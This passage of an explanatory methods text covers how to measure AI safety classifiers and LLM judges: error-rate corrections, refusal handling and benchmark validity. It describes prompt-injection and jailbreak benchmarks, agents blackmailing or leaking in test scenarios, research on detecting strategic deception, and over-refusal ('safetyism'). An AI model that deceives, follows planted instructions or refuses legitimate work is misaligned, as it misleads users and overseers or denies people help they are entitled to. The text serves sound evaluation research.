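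The rule fails if the scores aren't real probabilities. A classifier trained on balanced data will usually overestimate the risk in traffic where harm is rare, and the reasoning classifiers that Chegini and colleagues tested gave nearly certain scores even when they were wrong. A developer with labelled examples can avoid the problem by lowering the threshold as long as each additional harmful example caught adds fewer than r false alarms, after adjusting the counts to the expected prevalence of harm.

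How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after a flag. Ho and colleagues note that many more false alarms may be acceptable when the response is a phone call to confirm a large transfer than when it is blocking routine calls. A developer could reasonably use a low threshold for sending sessions to a reviewer and a much higher one for blocking them.

Reviewers also have limited time. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression raises 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and their neural network raises 58. The logistic regression catches about two more of the 20 hijacks, with roughly 80 extra false alarms for each. A team that can read only 60 sessions in every 1,000 should prefer the neural network, even if it would accept that many false alarms to catch another hijack, because it would have to leave most of the logistic regression's alerts unread, including most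 of the real ones.

Blocking everything can be justified when a miss is harmful enough. On the 1,000 items above, flagging all of them becomes better than using classifier C once a miss is worse than 193 false alarms. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. It passed those questions to a weaker model, which made each false alarm less harmful than a refusal would have been. But to tell whether a blanket block is justified, a developer still needs to know how many requests are harmless and what share of them the best available classifier would pass.

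Every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, whether or not anyone has worked it out. That ratio is uncertain, and putting a number on how a suicide or a poisoning compares with an annoyed user can look more precise than it is. The harms may not simply add up either, since one catastrophe can outweigh everything else and repeated refusals can drive a user away for good. False alarms can also do more than annoy, as when a nurse can't get an answer about a patient's blood test. But a developer who knows that the break-even ratio is 264 needs to decide only whether a miss is more than 264 times as bad as a false alarm, which is easier than giving an exact figure.

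Ranking by recall is reasonable when every candidate's false positive rate is already acceptable. *HALLMARK* concedes that it may be right to rank by recall, depending on the cost ratio, the prevalence and how much reviewers can handle. *PreAct-Bench* requires in advance that a monitor miss no more than 25% of unethical cases and have a precision of at least 70% at a prevalence of 8%. None of the seven models compared met both requirements. Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9% but had a precision of 35%, and GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 30.8%.

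When a miss is worse than a false positive, there is good reason to lower the threshold, or to rank classifiers by recall among those that stay within a stated limit on false positives. Specificity still belongs in the results, because F is one of the terms in the cost formula.

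## Correcting for errors in the safety judge

When a paper reports that 10% of a model's outputs were unsafe, the figure is usually the share that a judge flagged. It includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out its misses. In the sample of 1,040 responses that Wan and colleagues checked by hand, 4.6% were successful attacks, but Llama Guard 3 would have flagged 6.3% and the HarmBench classifier 3.2%. Researchers can correct a flag rate if they know how often the judge errs on safe outputs and how often it errs on unsafe ones. They can measure both error rates by comparing the judge's labels with human labels.

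### From the flag rate to the true rate

The formula for a production flag rate also applies to a judge. If a share x of the outputs is really unsafe, it can be rewritten as

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × x,

and solving for x gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

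Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a model's outputs. The true rate of unsafe outputs is then (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. Out of 1,500 outputs, 100 are unsafe and 1,400 are safe, and the judge flags 80 of the unsafe ones and 70 of the safe ones. The 150 flags overstate the number of unsafe outputs by half, even though the judge missed a fifth of them.

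The same judge would understate the rate for a model that misbehaved more than 20% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and miss rates, which here is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. Below 20%, false positives outnumber misses, so the judge overstates the rate.

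F1 isn't enough to correct for the judge's errors, because the formula needs sensitivity and specificity separately. Suppose classifiers A, B and C, which all have an F1 of 0.593, each judged a model's outputs and flagged 15% of them.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.942 | 15% | 15.8% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.900 | 15% | 7.1% |
| C | 0.96 | 0.858 | 15% | 1.0% |

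A reader who knew only the F1 score and flag rate couldn't tell whether the model misbehaves 1% or 16% of the time.

### How precise the correction is

Researchers have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a set of outputs that both a person and the judge have labelled. Small calibration sets give uncertain estimates. Lee and colleagues, who first posted their method in November 2025, calculate a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty as well as for the random error in the flag rate. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

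[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² C(1 − C)/m₀ + x² S(1 − S)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the flag rate among n judged outputs, x is the corrected rate, S and C are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe outputs in the calibration set. The method also makes some small adjustments for small samples.

For the judge that flagged 150 of 1,500 outputs, a calibration set of 100 unsafe and 100 safe outputs gives a 95% interval for the true unsafe rate from 0% to about 12%. Treating the judge's labels as the truth gives an interval from 8.5% to 11.5%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 6.7%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors nearly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

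Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the judge's specificity. The corrected rate would be 4.1% if specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, and 9.1% if it were 0.97. Raising or lowering the sensitivity by ten points would only change the estimate to 5.9% or 7.7%, respectively. When harm is rare, almost all outputs are safe, so a small error in the false positive rate affects far more outputs than an equal error in sensitivity.

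Labels for safe outputs are therefore more useful here than labels for unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then using the pilot's error rates and the flag rate to decide how to divide the labels between safe and unsafe outputs. In this example, their rule would put about 164 of the 200 labels on safe outputs, which would narrow the interval to roughly 1% to 11%.

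Dividing by J makes the correction unstable for poor judges. When J is 0.75, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1.3 points. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.20 and the same error moves the estimate by 5 points. When J is zero, the formula gives no estimate because it divides by zero.

A team with 200 human labels could also estimate the rate without the judge. If a person labelled 200 randomly chosen outputs and found about 6.7% of them unsafe, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 11%, narrower than either interval from the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge is worth using, assuming that it can grade unlimited outputs and that its sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both are below about 0.85, labelling outputs directly is always more precise. If both are 0.95, the judge helps only when the true rate is between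 about 6% and 94%. By the same formula, a judge helps measure a harm that occurs in 1% of outputs only if it is right about 99% of the time on both classes.

This standard is hard to meet in safety work, where the harm of interest often occurs less than 1% of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

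### Estimating the rate from a random sample

Other methods combine the judge's labels with human labels on a random sample of the same outputs. Suppose people label 300 of the 1,500 outputs and find 20 unsafe, while the judge flags 30 of those 300. In this sample, the judge overstates the unsafe rate by 10 in 300, or 3.3 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts this difference from the judge's 10% flag rate on all 1,500 outputs, which again gives 6.7%.

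A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human labels:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (overall flag rate − flag rate in the sample).

The researcher chooses λ to minimize the variance. When the judge is good, λ is large and the judge's labels on the other outputs make the estimate more precise. A poor judge gives a λ near zero, so the estimate is roughly the rate that people found. The method doesn't divide by J, so using a poor judge wastes effort but doesn't make the estimate unstable.

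Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. In their simulations of a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, or 40 to 50 per pair of models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++. The judges in that test were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and they predicted people's preferences, which may be harder than recognising unsafe content.

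*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the unsafe rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible. The paper uses it to estimate how often Alpaca-7B, an older open model, gave unsafe responses in the SafeRLHF dataset. The method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the leading alternatives, including PPI++. With few human labels, also grouping outputs by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to more than 30%. The method reduces variance by allowing a small bias. If failures are rare, that bias comes mainly from a wrong range for the false positive rate.

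The Rogan–Gladen correction still has one important advantage over PPI, which is that it doesn't need the labelled sample to have the same share of unsafe outputs as the full set. Teams often add unsafe examples to a calibration set because a random sample would contain too few. In a calibration set of 100 unsafe and 100 safe outputs, for example, the judge flags 85 of the 200, or 42.5%, which is 7.5 points below the true 50%. PPI would add those 7.5 points to the overall flag rate of 10% and report 17.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 6.7%, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many outputs of each kind are in the set. Simulations by Lee and colleagues show the same bias in PPI.

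PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a team that can label a random sample of every model's outputs. A team with an enriched or older calibration set needs Rogan–Gladen, which is likely to give wide intervals.

### When the judge errs more on some models

Reusing a calibration set for a new model saves labelling, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.95 on model X but 0.90 on model Y, perhaps because Y's refusals repeat more of the harmful request. Both models are unsafe 5% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 on both. It flags 8.75% of X's outputs and 13.5% of Y's. Correcting both with the error rates from X gives 5% for X and 11.3% for Y, so Y looks more than twice as unsafe as X. The correction widens the gap between the models from 4.75 to 6.3 percentage points because it divides the difference in flag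 rates, which comes entirely from false alarms, by J, which is 0.75 for X.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. The judges graded answers as correct or incorrect, so this isn't a safety result, but the arithmetic is the same. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen.

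| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With a judge this poor, no method recovered the true difference between the models well. With shared calibration, the correction made the error larger and the 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident that the worse model was better. Separate calibration for each model removed this false confidence, but its intervals were more than 90 points wide. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overstated its lead.

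Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, with confidence intervals, before sharing a calibration set. However, a small difference in J is not enough to make sharing safe. On the benchmark's mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. Shared calibration still gave Qwen a statistically clear lead of 6 to 9 points.

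Chen and colleagues also found large differences in the judge's specificity depending on which models it compared. GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each estimate rests on only about 50 labelled comparisons, so part of the gap may be chance. But a safety leaderboard that applies one judge to twenty models should at least check the judge against a sample of human labels for each model, especially for new models whose style differs from those in the original calibration set.

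### A judge that flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate was supposed to mark bad conversations as failures. In one batch of 100 test conversations, it marked none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Most concerned service quality, such as items appearing in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered. A few recurring problems in the wider study involved safety, including how the agent handled allergies.

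When the flag rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity minus one, which can't be positive, so the formula returns zero or a negative number for any judge better than chance, however many defects there are. If the gate never flags anything, its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is one, so J, the formula's denominator, is zero and the correction is undefined.

A result with no flags can be reassuring if a team knows how often the judge catches problems. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags none of 100 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate of problems is below about 3.7%, with 95% confidence. Without a measured sensitivity, a team can't calculate this limit, and Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that a gate that flags nothing leaves the true rate undetermined.

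The gate flagged nothing because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored each conversation and wrote notes about suspected bugs, but the gate did not use its scores. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote such notes for 125, and the gate failed none of those. Calibrating only the language model would not have revealed this problem, so a team needs to compare human labels with the output it actually reports.

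Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the gate flags some conversations. If it reported defects in 10% of conversations, with a sensitivity of about 0.2 and a specificity between 0.95 and 1, the true rate would be roughly 29% to 56%. They didn't measure specificity, and their sensitivity counts recurring patterns instead of individual conversations, so the example shows only that the undercount could be large.

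Human reviewers also miss defects. Two people independently checked 80 of the conversations. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. Every method in this section corrects the judge's rate toward the rate human reviewers would find, which may itself be too low.

### Outputs that receive no label

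Some outputs never get a label, because the model's answer is unreadable, the judge declines to grade it or a request fails. Many papers drop these outputs and calculate the rate from the rest. That rate is accurate only if the dropped outputs resemble the labelled ones.

In the July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid output on only 116 of 300 InjecAgent items and resisted the planted instructions in 37 of those, for a robustness of 31.9% among valid outputs. Counting all 184 invalid outputs as successful attacks lowers its robustness to 12.3% (37/300), while counting them all as safe raises it to 73.7% (221/300).

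| Model | Valid outputs, of 300 | Robustness, valid outputs only | Invalid counted as attacks | Invalid counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 194 | 59.8% | 38.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4.1-nano appears to be more robust than o3-mini when only valid outputs count, but its range extends ten points below o3-mini's score, so the data don't show which is more robust. Across 21 models, those with more general knowledge tended to give more valid outputs (rank correlation +0.55). Excluding invalid outputs therefore removes more of the evidence about weaker models.

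There is a reasonable case for counting invalid outputs as safe, since an agent that produces an unreadable command can't carry out the attacker's instruction. But this protection depends on the agent's failure to write a valid command, so a less strict parser or a better version of the model could remove it. The range between the two bounds covers both ways of counting invalid outputs, but it doesn't include sampling error, which adds further uncertainty.

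Refusals cause the same problem for a classifier's own error rates, as when Claude models screened sequences for *BioFirewall*. The table gives the counts under that study's two scoring conventions and adds a third, which counts refusals as passes.

| Model and treatment of refusals | Toxins flagged | Benign sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, excluded | 2 of 83 (2.4%) | 0 of 226 (0%) |
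| Sonnet 5, counted as flags | 401 of 482 (83.2%) | 136 of 362 (37.6%) |
| Sonnet 5, counted as passes | 2 of 482 (0.4%) | 0 of 362 (0%) |
| Opus 4.8, excluded | 32 of 114 (28.1%) | 5 of 338 (1.5%) |
| Opus 4.8, counted as flags | 400 of 482 (83.0%) | 29 of 362 (8.0%) |
| Opus 4.8, counted as passes | 32 of 482 (6.6%) | 5 of 362 (1.4%) |

Excluding refusals instead of counting them as flags cuts Sonnet 5's sensitivity by a factor of about 35 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of three. A refusal doesn't show that the model examined the sequence. But a system using Opus 4.8 that also blocks refused sequences would stop 83% of these toxins and only 8% of the benign sequences, which is useful whatever caused the refusals. If the system let refused sequences through, it would catch only 6.6% of the toxins. How to score a refusal therefore depends on what the system does with it, and readers can work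 out the score for a given system only from the counts.

The reason for a missing label also matters, because researchers can usually repeat a failed call, whereas a refusal is part of how the model behaves. *BioFirewall* separates refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers. In a smaller test of 200 sequences, the researchers got no response from DeepSeek-v4-flash for 65 and recorded these as missing calls. Unlike the Claude models' refusals, these missing calls were split almost evenly between toxins and benign sequences.

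A paper should therefore give the number of unscored items in each true class, with the reasons, and report the result with all of them counted each way. If the true classes are unknown, the paper can still give the total number of unscored items and both bounds. Suppose the judge in the worked example flagged 150 of 1,500 outputs but failed to label 75. Correcting the flag rate among the 1,425 labelled outputs gives an estimate of 105 unsafe ones. The true rate across all 1,500 is then 7% if all 75 unlabelled outputs were safe and 12% if all were unsafe, before allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

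## Stating the behaviour a score measures

Every cell of a confusion matrix depends on what counts as unsafe. Changing the definition moves items from one row to the other, which changes a classifier's sensitivity and specificity even if the classifier labels every item as before. To interpret either rate, readers need to know the target behaviour, meaning the specific conduct or content the researchers counted as unsafe.

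People who design exams and psychological tests have long dealt with this problem. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, describes validation as evaluating the plausibility of claims based on a score. A benchmark score is therefore valid only for particular interpretations and uses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, lists the inferences in Kane's approach as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

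Suppose a guard model has a sensitivity of 0.80 on a benchmark. The scoring inference is that the benchmark's labels match the intended definition of unsafe. The generalisation inference is that the guard would catch about 80% of other items of the same kind, and the extrapolation inference is that it would catch about 80% of the harmful requests a product receives. The decision inference is that this rate is good enough to install the guard. Each inference needs its own evidence, and Kane warns that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on it.

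Many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure, or evidence that they measure it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with a team of 29 experts. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" given as an example. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

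### Where a benchmark draws the line

Qwen Guard came first by recall in the comparison of 14 guards because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. They reasoned that such content is harmful in context and that a working system must either block or allow each item. They also published the results of counting the label as safe. The specificities and J values below follow from their recall and precision figures.

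| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Youden's J | Rank by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 54% | 68.79% | 0.756 | 0.38 | 1st |
| Safe | 46.75% | 93% | 89.12% | 0.613 | 0.40 | 10th |

The guard called about 37% of the unsafe items and about 39% of the safe ones controversial, so the label does not separate them on this benchmark. Counting it as unsafe raises recall only because the guard then flags far more items of both kinds. F1 rises by 0.14, but J falls slightly. These results weaken Harsh and colleagues' argument that the extra catches outweigh the extra false positives.

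The benchmark's labels depend on a similar choice, the toxicity cut-off for items from RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies 67,521 of the 79,331 items. Harsh and colleagues repeated the analysis with cut-offs above and below the original 0.5, and Qwen Guard flagged the same 53,000 or so items each time.

| Toxicity cut-off | Unsafe share of items | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | F1 of always "unsafe" |
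|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

With a higher cut-off, only the most toxic texts count as unsafe, and the guard catches a larger share of them. Its specificity falls because the milder texts it flags now count as safe. Its F1 also falls, but goes from well below the constant baseline's F1 to well above it.

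Harsh and colleagues report that the ranking of guards is stable across cut-offs, but this is true only of the leaders. Qwen Guard has the highest recall at all five cut-offs they tried, while PoliteGuard falls from fourth by recall at a cut-off of 0.3 to tenth at 0.7.

### What "missed unsafe content" means

Even with the cut-off fixed, the benchmark mixes very different kinds of unsafe items. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests that someone might send to a chatbot. BeaverTails contains examples that people labelled by type of harm. The unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts are naturally occurring text that an automated tool rated as toxic. They make up 73% of the 43,393 unsafe items, while HarmBench supplies only 103.

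| Recall by source | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | BeaverTails | RealToxicityPrompts | All unsafe items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| EthicalEye | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

EthicalEye, a toxicity classifier, has nearly twice the overall recall of Llama Guard, but it catches only 7% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 92% for Llama Guard. A company that wanted to block harmful requests and chose between the two by overall recall would therefore pick the worse filter. Similarly, GPT-OSS Safeguard misses 75% of the benchmark's unsafe items, but that figure doesn't measure the share of harmful requests it lets through.

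Llama Guard does much better on explicit harm than on implicit harm. Harsh and colleagues suggest this is because it relies on keywords instead of understanding the text, but its policy could also explain the gap. Llama Guard checks for 14 hazards, and swearing isn't one of them. It catches 81% of the items in the violence category and 12% of those in the profanity category, which is roughly what a guard following that policy should do. But the policy does cover hate speech, and Llama Guard catches only 33% of those items. Some of the rest may be real misses, and others may be harmless texts that the toxicity tool scored too high.

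A difference in policy is a less convincing explanation for GPT-OSS Safeguard's disagreements with the benchmark's labels, because Harsh and colleagues gave the model instructions written for the benchmark's own categories. But the labels on RealToxicityPrompts came from a toxicity score, not from anyone applying those instructions, so when the model and a label disagree there, either could be wrong.

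The benchmark also leaves out harms that many buyers would expect it to cover. Harsh and colleagues removed requests about terrorism, weapons and cybercrime because they classed these as security risks rather than safety risks. A guard could therefore miss every request for help with building a bomb without lowering its score.

### Four benchmarks of agent safety

Benchmarks can also differ in what the model has to do. Wang and colleagues describe the differences among the four benchmarks in their July 2026 audit.

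| Benchmark | Role of the model | Task | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Judges | Label stored agent records as safe or unsafe | The model's verdicts against reference labels |
| InjecAgent | Acts | Respond to tool results that contain an attacker's instructions | Fixed rules |
| AgentHarm | Acts | Carry out or refuse harmful tasks with several steps | Grading criteria, partly applied by another language model |
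| AgentDojo | Acts | Do useful work in a simulated environment while resisting planted instructions | The final state of the environment |

Among the 18 models with results on the first three benchmarks, a model can score high on one benchmark and low on another. In the table below, higher scores are safer on every benchmark, and the InjecAgent scores count only valid outputs.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
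|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Nova-Pro | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but it has the lowest specificity on R-Judge and one of the lowest scores on InjecAgent. Whether it ranks as the safest model or one of the least safe therefore depends on the benchmark.

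The 0.89 is harder to interpret because AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe. Its safety score is one minus the average fraction of the completion criteria that the agent meets on each harmful task. A model that refuses nine tasks in ten and completes the tenth scores 0.90, and so does one that attempts all ten and meets a tenth of the criteria on each. The benchmark records refusals separately but doesn't use them in this score. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs on InjecAgent were invalid, so poor tool use could account for some of its apparent safety on AgentHarm. If so, a more capable successor that was equally willing to help with harmful tasks would score worse.

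Researchers can check what a benchmark measures by comparing it with other tests of the same behaviour, which should rank models similarly. Such agreement is called convergent evidence. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a jailbreak test, in which they put 50 forbidden prompts into three templates designed to get past a model's safeguards. Across 19 models, the rank correlation between the two tests was +0.72 after adjusting for scores on the MMLU and GPQA knowledge tests. The 95% interval, from resampling the companies that developed the models, was +0.17 to +0.97.

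This is fairly good evidence that AgentHarm measures willingness to help with harmful requests, because the jailbreak test measures the same thing in a different setting. For the same reason, it isn't evidence of general safety. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was +0.13, not distinguishable from zero. R-Judge specificity (−0.11) and InjecAgent robustness (+0.21) had no clear relation to the jailbreak results either.

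The +0.72 correlation also depends on which models completed AgentHarm. Two had no usable result, and if both had scored 0.90, the correlation would fall to +0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.90. Both tests used graders from OpenAI, which could inflate the correlation, but replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini lowered it only to +0.67.

### Labelling deception

Deception is harder to label than a harmful request, which a person can check against a written policy. The right label for deception depends on what the model believes and is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector properly.

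Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind are concerned with strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. A model can say untrue things without doing that. It may be mistaken, be playing a part, or have learned a reflex, like a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Smith and colleagues compare such behaviour to an opossum playing dead, because the model responds to a trigger but probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

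A detector's error rates depend heavily on how the researcher labels false statements that a model makes while playing a character. In an invented set of 200 transcripts, the model deceives strategically in 10, says false things while playing a character in 50, and says what it believes in 140. A detector flags 9 of the first group, 40 of the second and 7 of the third.

| Definition of the positive class | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
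|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception only | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Any knowing falsehood, including role-play | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Strategic deception, with role-play left out of the test | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The detector did the same thing in every row. A paper that reported "a precision of 0.88 for deception" would be using the second definition, but a reader worried about scheming models would probably assume the first.

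Role-play matters because researchers often use invented scenarios to get models to lie. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The President asks whether everything is secure after an incident that only the agent knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. Under MASK's rule, the answer is dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone.

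To test this, the researchers asked several models whether MASK's prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger and newer models mostly answered no, and judged real developers' prompts much more plausible. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models more likely to doubt the prompts, so the answers don't prove that Gemini treated the scene as fiction when it answered the President.

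A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. But with the MASK prompts, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that Gemini probably came to believe it was Qwen. If so, "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake, and a detector that flags it raises a false alarm. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still knew its own name would count the same flag as a true positive.

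Defining the behaviour as any knowing falsehood, instead of only strategic deception, makes examples easier to produce. Researchers still need to know what the model believes, since a false statement counts only if the model knows it is false. This definition also leaves out an important behaviour, which is deceiving people with carefully chosen true statements.

Asking a model what it believes is often enough when it has no reason to lie, but a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie about its beliefs. Researchers can instead change what the listener already knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Or they can read the model's written reasoning, which makes labelling easy when the model states an intention to deceive. But if they rely on the reasoning alone, they will label every case of unstated deception as safe. A detector that only searched the reasoning for talk of deceiving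 someone could then get a perfect score, even though the test didn't measure whether it catches models that deceive without writing it down.

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector developed on role-play might also work on strategic deception, but nobody can check this without trustworthy examples of strategic deception. Until such examples exist, researchers can defend only a narrower claim, such as that the detector recognises false statements in MASK's role-play scenarios.

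### Telling a judge what to look for

The judge's instructions also have to specify the target behaviour. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well language models detect "hidden intentions", their term for covert attempts to steer what users think or do. They defined ten categories, including commercial manipulation, false claims of authority and emotional manipulation. They built a test set of 4,000 prompts and set up two small models so that half of the responses contained an obvious example of the relevant category. The labels record whether the setup was meant to produce the behaviour, and human annotators checked about a tenth of them.

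Each judge worked under two conditions. Its instructions described the category to look for in one and mentioned only manipulation in general in the other. Three judges also worked under a third condition, with the definitions of all ten categories. The J values below follow from the published error rates.

| Judge | What it was told | False positive rate | Miss rate | F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
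| GPT-4.1 | The category | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| | All ten categories | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| | No category | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | The category | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| | All ten categories | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| | No category | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| o3 | The category | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| | All ten categories | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
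| | No category | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

When instructed to look for manipulation in general, without a category, o3 missed more than half of the examples. Claude Opus 4's miss rate instead fell from 0.07 to 0.02, but its false positive rate rose from 0.15 to 0.66. General instructions evidently leave each model to use its own definition of manipulation, and these two models' definitions differed widely.

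Srivastav and colleagues conclude that giving a judge all ten definitions rather than none improves detection. F1 improves for all three judges, but J clearly improves only for o3. The two GPT models caught more examples, but their extra false alarms cancelled the gain in J.

Some of those false alarms may be correct. Each response is labelled for only one category, so a judge with general instructions could notice manipulation of another kind and have its answer counted as a false positive. That can't explain the misses, because the labelled behaviour was present. The researchers deliberately made these examples obvious. Manipulation in ordinary use is likely to be subtler, so the miss rates there could be higher.

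One of the ten categories is "safetyism", which includes refusing legitimate questions because they seem risky. This test set counts such refusals as harmful, whereas AgentHarm counts every refusal as safe. A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on AgentHarm but manipulative on this test set.

GPT-4.1's sensitivity of 0.88 applies to an auditor who already suspects a particular kind of manipulation. For an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, sensitivity is 0.80 and there are about twice as many false alarms. Both results are for "detecting hidden intentions", so a paper has to publish the judge's instructions along with the error rates.

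### Choosing a model with a broad safety score

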